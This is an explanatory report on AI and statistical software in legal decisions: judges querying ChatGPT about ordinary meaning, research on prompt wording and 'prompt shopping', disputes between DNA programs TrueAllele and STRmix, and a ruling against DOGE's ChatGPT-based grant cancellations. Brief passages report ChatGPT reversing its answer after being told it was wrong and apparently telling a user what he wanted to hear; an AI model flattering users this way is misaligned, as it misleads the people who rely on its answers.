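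Deahl then used ChatGPT to test what he had called common knowledge. For comparison, he also asked it about an earlier case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside in the cold. Shanker responded with a question about another earlier case, which concerned a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The court had held that the prosecution had not proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the car was worth $1,000 or more, because nobody had given evidence of its mileage or maintenance. The table gives the questions in shortened form.

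| Judge | Question | ChatGPT's answer | What the judge made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F, with the windows down a few inches? | Yes, very harmful | It matches common sense |
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends on several factors | The court was right to overturn that conviction |
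| Shanker | How much would a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid have been worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 | ChatGPT is confident where the court found too little proof |
| Deahl | Was such a car worth more than $1,000, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Likely, but it depends on condition and mileage | ChatGPT agrees with the court after all |
| Deahl | Does leaving the dog create a strong likelihood of harm, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Yes | Ross's conviction should stand |

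Asking how much the Intrepid was worth calls for a best estimate, which can be far above $1,000 and still leave room for doubt about a particular car. If the question is whether the value exceeded $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt, the answer has to consider exceptions. Both of ChatGPT's answers are sensible, and each suited the judge who had asked. Shanker's example shows the danger of treating a confident answer to an everyday question as a legal finding, as Deahl had done with his first question about the dog. Because the two questions differed, it doesn't prove that ChatGPT has a lower standard of proof than the court.

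That question also left out the facts that mattered most to the majority, namely the possible shade and the officer's observation that Cinnamon looked fine after about 40 minutes in the car. If ChatGPT had given the same answer with those facts included, it would have helped Deahl's case, but neither side reports asking it that way. ChatGPT also answered as if advising an owner on whether to take her dog along, and it recommended leaving the dog at home. A needless warning does such an owner little harm, but a criminal court has to be cautious in the other direction, because any reasonable doubt must benefit the defendant.

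Deahl was aware of some of these problems. He wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could tell him that the forty-first element is niobium. He argued only that something is much more likely to be common knowledge if it is true than if it is false. He also had three law clerks repeat his first question, and every answer began with "Yes". Using ChatGPT this way is reasonable, but it depends on the chatbot being right about dogs in cars, and the parties could not question a witness about that. The majority's own internet research had the same weakness. It included a claim from an Energy Department page that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby asphalt. Shanker stressed that he cited such sources only to show that common sense can be mistaken, and that a trial might well have debunked them.

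Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about the use of AI in courts. He called both colleagues' queries good examples because the judges had considered how much the answers were worth and had not delegated the decision. His main concern was confidentiality. A judge who uploads the briefs to a chatbot that trains on its users' input could reveal that she is on the panel before the court announces it. Uploading a draft decision could leak the court's deliberations, and uploading unredacted files could leak someone's social security number. He saw more room for judges to use AI for summaries and first drafts if the tools are secure. He also raised the risk of bias, and he thought judges' duty to be competent would require them to understand the technology even if they avoid it.

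Howard saw no risk to confidentiality in Deahl's question because it was so general. That generality also makes the chatbot's answer weaker evidence, because the question left out the particulars of the case.

### Small changes in wording

The judges in *Ross* could see that their questions differed. Waldon and colleagues tried to reverse a model's answers with changes that a reader might not notice. They used Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and fixed its settings so that others could reproduce the results. They asked Newsom's question about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and the model answered that it could be, though "hardscaping" was more precise. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, the model answered that such an installation is "not typically considered" landscaping.

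Waldon and colleagues also replaced Newsom's question about "physically restrained" with one about what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase in ordinary English. The model listed six, the last of which was a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. They think this contradicts its earlier answer. This example is less convincing than the trampoline one, because a request for several meanings naturally brings up some remote ones, and the new answer still began by describing restraint "by physical means".

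Waldon and colleagues used one small model, took one answer to each question, and deliberately edited the questions until the answers changed. They call the demonstration a proof of concept and accept that larger models may give more stable answers. It shows that innocent-looking changes can reverse an answer, but not how often they do. They also cite a far broader study by Jonathan Choi, a law professor, and describe its results as similar to theirs.

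Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whose experiment Waldon and colleagues describe, put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times:

- 68 answers were a plain yes
- 18 were that it could be landscaping, but not in the traditional sense
- 14 were that it could be landscaping if certain conditions were met

None of the answers was a plain no; they differed in how much they qualified a yes. The qualifications matter in an insurance dispute, where the traditional sense of a word might decide who pays. At these rates, a judge who asks once has a 68% chance of getting a plain yes and may never learn of the doubt. If she asks ten times, the chance of getting only plain yeses is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. The method Newsom used in *Deleon* would therefore almost certainly have revealed the doubt in *Snell*.

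The same variation helps someone who wants a particular answer. A lawyer looking for a qualified yes would need about three attempts on average (1 / 0.32) and could then quote only the last one. Repeating the question doesn't protect against slanted wording, because the wording can push all ten answers in the same direction.

Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its answer of yes was wrong. It changed its answer, and when they asked the original question again, it replied that landscaping typically does not include such a trampoline. Waldon and colleagues point out that no judge would publish such an exchange, so they looked for questions that seem neutral.

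### Do chatbots reflect ordinary readers?

Newsom's case for chatbots depends on their training data. In *Snell* he wrote that most of it seems to reflect how normal people use language in everyday life. Waldon and colleagues reply that this leaves out the later stages of training, in which companies adjust a model with specially written question-and-answer pairs and with ratings of its answers. Some of this material comes from other AI models, and some of it is poor. In one public dataset, raters gave the second-highest score for helpfulness to an answer that listed "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung".

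A model's statements about language may not match its own use of it either. Waldon and colleagues cite research by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models generally give a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". But when the researchers asked models whether a sentence was good English, the answers could contradict those probabilities. Similarly, a model might rarely produce the word "landscaping" near a trampoline and still answer yes when a judge asks whether the word fits. Its answer may imitate what websites write about words instead of summarising how people use them.

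These findings are good reasons for doubt, but they don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary meaning wrong. A few bad entries in two public datasets show that errors enter the training data, but Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of those errors. They also report results from Choi, which suggest that the effect of later training varies with the question and the model.

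The most direct test would be to ask people. Newsom thought surveying every living speaker would be ideal but unrealistic. A sample would be enough, and researchers have already surveyed ordinary Americans about the grammar of a disputed sentencing law. Justice Gorsuch referred to their results in his dissent in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Pulsifer v. United States*. If chatbots' answers usually matched the results of such surveys, judges would have a better reason to consult chatbots where no survey exists.

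Agreement among chatbots is a poor substitute for that test. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from different companies, but all three learned largely from internet text, which increasingly includes the output of other models. Like decision trees trained on the same cases, they can share errors. Their definitions matched the one Rosenbaum built from dictionaries, which gives Newsom some support. But the training text also includes online dictionary definitions, so the match may only show that the chatbots learned those definitions.

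### Dictionaries and disclosed questions

Judges who don't use chatbots face these problems too. Critics of textualism have long complained of "dictionary shopping", in which a judge picks the dictionary that supports the result she wants. Waldon and colleagues also cite experiments on legal interpretation in which people overestimated how many others shared their reading of a text. Newsom wants chatbots to support the older tools, not replace them, and he doesn't claim scientific certainty. A judge who is too sure of her own reading might benefit from a chatbot answer that contradicts it.

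No judge in *Deleon* or *Ross* describes changing a vote because of a chatbot. Newsom reported that ChatGPT's first definition "basically squared" with what he had assumed, and Deahl found that the answers fitted his common sense perfectly. Reliance is usually measured by whether people change their answers, and by that measure the judges did not rely on the chatbots, though the agreement may have made them more confident.

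The better argument for these judges is that they disclosed what they did. Newsom printed his question and all 30 answers, so anybody can look for slanted wording or try a different question, which is impossible with a judge's private intuition. Deahl could challenge the majority's point about the Intrepid because Shanker had quoted the exact question. Disclosure helped the parties less, because the questions appeared in the opinions, after the lawyers had filed their arguments. Nothing suggests that the judges let either side respond to the answers first.

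Disclosure also reveals only the questions a judge chose to publish. A judge, or a lawyer writing a brief, could try a dozen neutral-sounding versions and publish only the one that gave the answer they wanted, which Waldon and colleagues call "prompt shopping". They argue that this makes chatbots no better than dictionaries, and possibly worse, because judges have had decades to become sceptical of dictionaries. Outsiders can't rerun the published queries exactly either, because companies keep changing their models and the hidden instructions that accompany each question. The models Newsom used are now more than two years old.

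For any use of such models in legal interpretation, Waldon and colleagues offer a checklist with five recommendations. Neither case meets all of them.

| Recommendation | *Deleon* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|
| Use open models | Free versions of three closed systems | ChatGPT, also closed |
| Record the settings | Model names, date, question and all 30 answers, but not the temperature | Questions and some full answers, but no model version or date |
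| Use several models and prompts | Three chatbots, one question | One chatbot, several questions |
| Check specific claims independently | Compared with dictionary definitions | No outside check of the car's price |
| Involve experts in the subject | None mentioned | None mentioned |

In support of the first recommendation, Waldon and colleagues argue that if a court treats a model's output as evidence, the opposing party must be able to query the same model under the same conditions. With an open model, a lawyer can download the exact version and repeat the query. The record should include any earlier exchanges in the chat, since they influence later answers, and the maximum answer length, because a tight limit favours whichever answer needs fewer words.

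### Asking for arguments instead of answers

Waldon and colleagues think judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a legal text means, even with all five precautions. They suggest using it as a "dialectical" partner that sets out competing readings and helps judges find arguments they have overlooked.

In *Deleon*, for example, a judge could ask for the strongest cases for and against finding that the cashier was physically restrained. One side might argue that the commentary introduces its examples with "such as", so a victim can be restrained without being tied up. The other might reply that "physically" would then add nothing, and that the increase would apply to almost every armed robbery. Both arguments appear in the opinions, and a judge can assess them by reading the guideline. She can't check a chatbot's statement about a phrase's ordinary meaning in the same way. A badly worded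 question would also do less damage, because the chatbot would usually leave out an argument rather than give her a wrong conclusion.

The benefit may be small in an ordinary appeal, where two lawyers have already presented the competing readings. It would be larger if both had missed something, or if one party had no lawyer. But a chatbot could still make one reading sound better than it is. In the debate experiments by Rahman and Carro, many people chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides, even though experts could verify the answers. Experts can't verify the meaning of "physically restrained" in the same way, so it would be hard to show that judges who consult a chatbot like this interpret the law better.

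### What courts have done since

None of the opinions in these three cases requires or forbids later courts to accept a chatbot's answer as evidence of ordinary meaning. Newsom wrote only for himself in both *Snell* and *Deleon*. In *Ross*, Deahl dissented and wrote that he would have looked more closely at the dangers of using AI if his opinion had set precedent. The majority used ChatGPT only to answer him.

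In their 2025 article, Waldon and colleagues discuss only two American examples of a judge asking a chatbot to interpret a legal text, both of them opinions by Newsom. They also list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have used chatbots to interpret the law, and others in Argentina, Peru, Mexico, the Netherlands and Britain who have used them for other judicial work. The judiciary of England and Wales has cautiously approved the use of AI in writing opinions.

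American courts have also begun to work out general rules for using AI. Howard belongs to an AI task force that the District of Columbia's courts set up in March 2024, and he describes a national effort to coordinate policy among state courts. Both deal with security, privacy, reliability and bias, which matter for any use of AI in a court.

It is unclear how far the practice has spread by late 2026. Published opinions are a poor guide, because a judge who consults a chatbot and gets an answer that matches her own view can leave the consultation out of her opinion.

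## Two DNA programs with different answers in one murder case

The appeal judges who consulted chatbots chose the system and the question themselves, but in a criminal trial the prosecution or the defence usually chooses them and asks the judge to admit the result as evidence. Before New York prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary with murdering a twelve-year-old boy, a program called TrueAllele had analysed the only DNA sample that might connect him to the killing, with inconclusive results. The prosecutors later used a rival program, STRmix, which linked him to the sample. In August 2016 the judge barred the STRmix result from the trial without deciding which program was right.

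TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, an American company, and STRmix from ESR, a research institute in New Zealand. Both are statistical programs, not chatbots. They take laboratory measurements and return a number, which an expert explains in court.

### From mixed DNA to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at around 15 to 20 places, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everybody has two versions of each locus, called alleles, one from each parent, so one person might have 6 and 9 repeats where another has 7 and 8. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. The height of a peak, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), shows roughly how much of that allele the sample contains.

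A mixture of two people's DNA can have up to four alleles at a locus, and the chart doesn't show which person each came from. Copying errors add false peaks called stutter. A stutter peak is usually one repeat shorter than the true peak and 10 to 15% as high, according to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* (2025). In very small samples, a real allele may leave no visible peak (drop-out), or stray DNA may add one (drop-in). Many laboratories ignore all peaks below a set height, called the analytical threshold, to keep out background noise.

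The two programs differ in their details, but both work roughly like this:

1. An analyst enters the peaks and says how many people contributed to the sample.
2. The program proposes a pair of alleles for each contributor at each locus, and an amount of DNA from each person.
3. It calculates what peaks this combination should produce, allowing for stutter and drop-out, and compares them with the real ones.
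4. It repeats this for a very large number of combinations, concentrating on those that fit well, and works out how strongly the data support each possible pair of alleles.
5. It compares the results with the suspect's DNA and reports a likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same peaks:

likelihood ratio = probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed / probability of the peaks if an unrelated person contributed instead

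A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. For example, suppose TrueAllele gives a 40% probability that the second person in a mixture has the suspect's pair of alleles at one locus, and 10% of the population has that pair. The ratio for the locus is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so small differences between programs at each locus can produce a very large difference in the final number. Ten loci like this one give 4¹⁰, or about a million, but if another program arrived at 2 for each locus, it would report about a thousand.

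The ratio equals the odds that a person contributed to a sample only if the other evidence left the question at fifty-fifty. Criminal Legal News leaves out this condition when it describes a STRmix result of 540 million as meaning that it was 540 million times "more likely than not" that a man had contributed. The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there.

### Can a program be a witness?

Courts have discussed these programs as if they might make judgments of their own, because no person can do the calculation by hand. DiFiore's 2022 decision for New York's highest court, *The People v. John Wakefield*, describes one such argument. Wakefield's trial concerned a man strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. For DNA from the back of the victim's shirt collar, the police laboratory could use only 4 of 15 loci and calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 that an unrelated person had contributed.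 TrueAllele also used the low peaks that the laboratory had ignored, and reported a ratio of 170 quintillion (170 followed by 18 zeros).

Wakefield's lawyers called TrueAllele a "black box" that used artificial intelligence to draw inferences. They argued that the program's source code was the real witness against him and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. The trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a computer program. The lawyers replied that their experts would study the code and suggest questions for Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, who was due to testify.

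The courts refused. An intermediate appeal court pointed out that a human analyst chooses the data, the questions and the number of runs, and it called Perlin the "true accuser". The highest court agreed that questioning him was enough. This reasonably answers the claim that the program acted alone, but it does less to address the practical worry behind that claim. Perlin could explain what the code was meant to do, but without the code the defence could not check whether it did so.

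### The ruling in *People v. Hillary*

Garrett Phillips died on 24 October 2011 after he was strangled in his family's apartment in Potsdam, New York. Hillary had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. The state police laboratory ruled Hillary out as a source of every sample from the apartment that it could compare, except for scrapings from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

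| Analysis of the scrapings | Who asked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own comparison | State police | Neither included nor excluded |
| TrueAllele | State police laboratory | Inconclusive |
| STRmix | Prosecution | Ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed |
| Random match statistic | Prosecution | 39 million |

The last two figures come from STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, and the others from the ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016). The prosecution obtained its figures from John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. In November 2015 a district attorney helping with the case had written to him that the DNA appeared "consistent with" Hillary's, and asked whether Buckleton could put a statistical weight on it. Hillary's lawyers asked Judge Catena to exclude both of Buckleton's results.

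New York courts first ask whether scientists generally accept a method, and then whether the experts applied it properly in the case. STRmix met the first requirement but not the second, because the state police laboratory had never done an internal validation, which means testing the program on known samples processed with the laboratory's own equipment.

Validation matters because STRmix needs six settings that vary between laboratories. The stutter settings were especially important in this case because STRmix estimated that the sample contained about 100 times as much of the boy's DNA as of the second person's. If the boy's peaks were 5,000 rfu high, the second person's would be about 50 rfu, while stutter from the boy's DNA could reach 500 to 750 rfu. A program that estimates stutter incorrectly could easily mistake some of it for a second person's DNA, or miss a second person who was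 really there.

Buckleton took some settings from other sources. He testified that the laboratory's data on one kind of stutter "did not serve the purpose", although he used them in an analysis that April. He also set the drop-in rate to zero. A higher rate would have helped Hillary by making it more plausible that some of the matching peaks were stray DNA. Buckleton openly called this approach the next best practice and expected the program to tolerate slight inaccuracies. Catena found that the prosecution couldn't lay a proper foundation for the result without the validation, but did not find that the settings had produced a wrong answer.

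The 2016 forensic science report by PCAST, a council that advised the American president, makes the same distinction between whether a method works in general and whether an examiner has applied it reliably to a particular sample. The ruling seems right on the second question, because a jury would have had great difficulty deciding how much to reduce the figure of 526,000 to account for settings that nobody had tested on this laboratory's data.

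Catena excluded the random match statistic because Buckleton himself said that it was unfair to Hillary. The statistic estimates how rare a matching profile is, but makes no allowance for alleles that Hillary has and the sample lacks. It was 74 times as large as the STRmix ratio. The prosecution asked Catena to reconsider, and he refused in a second ruling, *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016). The trial ended in an acquittal.

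### Did STRmix include or exclude Hillary?

Accounts of the case conflict on whether STRmix excluded Hillary. *TrueAllele® and STRmixTM*, a thesis from the University of California, Davis, says in its abstract that it did. That is very hard to believe, because the ruling shows that the prosecution wanted the jury to hear the STRmix result and the defence fought to keep it out. The ruling doesn't give the ratio, and the figure of 526,000 comes from STRmix's makers. But their competitor, Cybergenetics, also accepts that STRmix included Hillary at the threshold Buckleton used.

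The confusion may come from a claim about a different threshold. In *STRmix v. Buckleton* (2016), a memo that the defence gave to the judge, Perlin argued that the sample contained peaks between 30 and 50 rfu that could not have come from Hillary. Buckleton's threshold of 50 rfu removed these peaks. Perlin wrote that STRmix would exclude Hillary at 30 rfu, the threshold used in its published validation studies. STRmix's makers reply that 50 rfu was the state police laboratory's own validated threshold, and that at that level eleven alleles matched Hillary and none were left unexplained.

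Both descriptions of the peaks could be accurate. If a 40 rfu peak was an allele from the real killer, leaving it out hid evidence of Hillary's innocence, but if it was noise, including it would wrongly clear him. Perlin's memo gives no ratio for a run at 30 rfu. Each side also had a commercial interest in its own program.

The accounts of TrueAllele's result also differ. Catena's ruling calls it inconclusive. Cybergenetics' *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) says the program showed that Hillary was "not connected" to the evidence, and its *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) says the program "accurately" excluded him. Going by the ruling, which is the safer source, STRmix included Hillary and TrueAllele reached no conclusion.

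### A ratio of 24 and a ratio of over a million

A later federal drug case in California shows more clearly how two programs can come to differ. The defence asked for DNA tests on packages of drugs, and Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the results for one item. Both programs produced evidence against the defendant having contributed DNA, but the ratio was 24 to 1 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million to 1 from TrueAllele, depending on the population used for comparison.

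The odds after a DNA test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Allan, Bracamontes and colleagues (2023), in *All mixed up*, a talk from Cybergenetics, loosely describe the two programs' ratios as about one tenth and one millionth. If the odds that the defendant contributed DNA were 1 to 1 before the test, a ratio of one tenth changes them to 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. A ratio of one millionth reduces the probability to about one in a million.

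If the odds are even before the DNA result is considered, both results make it unlikely that he contributed to the sample. The difference between them matters more if the other evidence against him is strong. If that evidence makes it 99% likely that his DNA is in the sample (odds of 99 to 1), Thompson's STRmix figure reduces the probability to about 80% (odds of 99 to 24), so a jury could still think he probably handled the package. TrueAllele's lowest figure reduces it to about 1 in 12,000.

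Thompson examined the sample locus by locus and attributed the gap to differences in the thresholds, the modelling and the estimated shares of DNA from each person, and to TrueAllele's ad hoc procedure for assigning ratios at some loci. He concluded that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that laboratories should validate the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

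Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, reply that the real difference was in the data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 rfu, used 24. They ran STRmix again with other thresholds:

| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used by STRmix | STRmix ratio against the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 to 1 |
| 40 (as reported) | 24 | 24 to 1 |
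| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million to 1 |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million to 1 |

Lowering STRmix's threshold from 40 to 20 rfu added only 14 peaks but made its likelihood ratio more than a million times larger. At 10 rfu, the ratio was within a factor of about four of TrueAllele's lower figure. This is strong evidence that the threshold accounts for most of the gap between the two programs.

It is weaker evidence that TrueAllele's answer was better. Perlin and colleagues write that more data gave more information, yet the ratio fell when the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54. Their count of 210 peaks also exaggerates TrueAllele's advantage. Two people can have at most four different alleles at a locus, or 84 across the 21 loci, so at least 126 of the 210 peaks must have been something else, such as stutter or noise. TrueAllele is designed to model such peaks instead of discarding them, which may well help,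 but they are not 126 extra pieces of information about who touched the package. If some of the low peaks skewed both programs' results in the same way, their agreement at 10 rfu would be a shared error.

Nobody knows whose DNA was on the package, so the case cannot settle the argument. Both sides also had an interest in the argument, since the prosecutor had hired Thompson, and Cybergenetics had produced the result he criticised. There was no trial. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

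### How often the programs disagree

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a test of both programs on mock evidence. In 79 of 152 comparisons, the two ratios were within a factor of 100. In 40, they differed by a factor of at least 10,000. The researchers thought that only 14 of the differences might affect a conclusion, because in many of the others the ratios were too close to 1 to give much support either way. In the most extreme case, STRmix supported including a person and TrueAllele supported excluding the same person, and their ratios differed by a factor of roughly 100 trillion.

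The Davis thesis compared the programs on 36 mixtures and found no statistically significant difference overall. That result is useful to a laboratory deciding which program to buy, but it doesn't rule out a large difference on a particular defendant's sample. Large differences tend to occur when a person contributed very little DNA, as in both of these criminal cases.

Butler and colleagues quote an international commission's view that "there are no true likelihood ratios", because each ratio depends on a model and its assumptions. Tests on known samples can show how often a program supports the wrong conclusion, but they can't show that a ratio should have been 24 instead of 1.2 million. Researchers can check whether a program's ratios are about right on average (calibration), but this gets harder as the ratios grow. Checking a ratio of a billion directly would take more than a billion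 comparisons with people whose DNA is not in the sample.

### Choosing the program that helps

If two accepted programs can give different answers, a lawyer can look for the one that helps their case. When the prosecution in Hillary's case went to Buckleton, it already knew that TrueAllele's result had been inconclusive. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a second method can sometimes extract information that the first one missed. Defendants benefit from this too. Lydell Grant spent nearly a decade in prison in Texas after a conviction based partly on a DNA analysis that could not exclude him. Criminal Legal News reports that TrueAllele later excluded him, and that a search of the FBI's database then led to another man, who confessed.

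Reporting only the result that a party prefers can mislead the court. Suppose each program wrongly links an innocent person to 1% of difficult samples, and the two make their mistakes independently. A prosecutor who tries both and reports only the more incriminating result would present a false link in 1 − 0.99² of these cases, or about 2%, twice the error rate found in validating either program alone. Trying several thresholds would add further chances of a false link, although those results would not be independent.

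Cybergenetics proposes that anyone who uses STRmix on a small mixed sample should disclose the ratios for a whole range of thresholds. The proposal suits Cybergenetics, whose own program has no such setting, but the court in California would have learned far more from a range of ratios than from the single figure of 24. However, a jury would have no way to choose from a list running from 3 to 30 million. Laboratories can partly avoid this problem by setting the threshold in advance, using known samples to see where real alleles start to become indistinguishable from noise. Disclosing the other runs would then show how much the ratio depends on the threshold, without asking the jury to choose one.

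Butler and colleagues also think that comparing ratios from several programs and experts would help courts judge reliability. Hillary's case came close to such a comparison, but the judge didn't have to make it because he excluded STRmix for lack of validation. After that, it no longer mattered to the trial which program had analyzed the fingernail scrapings correctly.

### Validation and source code since 2016

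The validation gap that kept STRmix out of Hillary's trial has become less common. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 overview, cites a study that combined internal validations from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures. NYC OCME, New York City's medical examiner's office, tested a later version of STRmix on known samples before using it in casework. According to STRmix's makers, a judge in another New York case admitted STRmix evidence and noted that more than 90 articles had reviewed the software and its principles.

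Lawyers now also argue about whether a program's validation covers the particular sample. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), STRmix had linked Francisco Ortiz to a handgun by assuming that it carried DNA from five people, the most that the program's validation covered. Dan Krane, who had also testified for Hillary, gave the court good reason to think that there were six or more, and the court excluded the result. As in Hillary's case, the program had passed many tests but lacked the validation relevant to the case.

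Access to source code still depends on the court. In 2021, a year before the Wakefield decision, a New Jersey appeal court ordered Cybergenetics to show TrueAllele's code to the defence in *State v. Pickett*, with protections for the company's trade secrets. It appears to have been the first American appeal court to do so, according to Criminal Legal News. Anyone can read the code of EuroForMix, a newer program that does similar work. Such checks are needed because these programs can contain errors. Butler and colleagues mention a study comparing EuroForMix with STRmix that found a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter.

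The dispute about Hillary, though, was over which peaks the program should have received, so reading the code would not have settled it. The defence needed to run STRmix with other thresholds. Cybergenetics (2016) reports that ESR offered access under a confidentiality agreement, but the two sides disagreed about whether the defence had accepted the terms. Nobody had signed the agreement when the question became moot, eleven days after ESR sent it.

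## Court challenges to agencies that used AI

People who challenge a government agency may not learn that it used AI until a court makes it hand over its files. This happened in two American lawsuits decided in 2026. In the first, a judge struck down the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants, many of which ChatGPT had labelled as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In the second, a company that had lost an Army contract showed that officials had received an AI program's assessments of the bids, but the court let the award stand.

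### From a chatbot's labels to cancelled grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, museums and archives. Outside experts assess applications. Staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chairperson decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff then rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI and related subjects.

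On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, a White House body created to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders and soon took over the review. Neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities projects before, according to the ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

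Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated N/A. He pasted in the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

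| Grant that ChatGPT labelled as DEI | Its reason, in short |
|---|---|
| Exhibition about whaling | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Edition of surviving Roman laws | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| Radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
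| Documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | Addresses gender-based violence and amplifies marginalised voices |

The question probably contributed to these answers, because without a definition of DEI, almost any project about people or culture relates to it "at all". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred what Fox wanted to hear. Repeating the exercise with a definition and a more neutral question would test both explanations. Waldon and colleagues had already reversed a model's answer about trampolines with a smaller change in wording.

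Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a "DEI Rationale". About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 of the listed grants solely because the review identified them as related to DEI.

That leaves about 420 grants that DOGE cancelled on other grounds. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) therefore overstates ChatGPT's role by describing its outputs as the basis for all of the more than 1,400 cancellations. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, though grants without one could still be cancelled.

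### The acting chairman's objections

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know when he received the lists that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE needed a plan by the next morning and was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

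McDonald replied on 1 April that if a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

When lawyers later questioned McDonald under oath, he disagreed with the labels on several grants. One would have paid to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. ChatGPT had connected this with "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said "mischaracterizes the grant". He also saw no DEI in a project to digitise African-American newspapers, or in a Catholic university's Holocaust education programme, which DOGE had added to the list. His email had made the point only in general terms, so it is unclear which grants he would have singled out at the time.

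DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them between 1 and 3 April. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities". It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could not have known there was a label to contest.

### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

Three scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered a further search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT.

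The government then argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any classification based on viewpoint. It said Fox had used the chatbot only to bring out the "context" of the grants. Fox called the chatbot's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided what would count against a grant and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant for which Fox had read a "yes", disagreed with it and let the funding continue. Fox testified that he agreed with the label on the documentary about slave labour. McMahon summed up the government's excuse as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the chatbot.

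Her conclusion seems right, since otherwise an agency could escape responsibility for a decision by passing it through a chatbot. If Fox had rejected many of the labels, the government could have argued more plausibly that they were only advice, but it would still have been responsible for the question put to the chatbot.

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants, because Congress gave authority over them to the chairperson. The government had violated the First Amendment by withdrawing money from private speakers because of their viewpoint, and it had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Ascher explains the last ground with grants that ChatGPT flagged merely because their descriptions mentioned a particular race or gender, such as one for a book that "explores a Black-led project".

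None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the labels were coherent, because DOGE was deliberately singling out ideas it disfavoured. A better chatbot might have spared the whaling exhibition, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful. They would also have been unlawful if experts had read every application and made the same selection.

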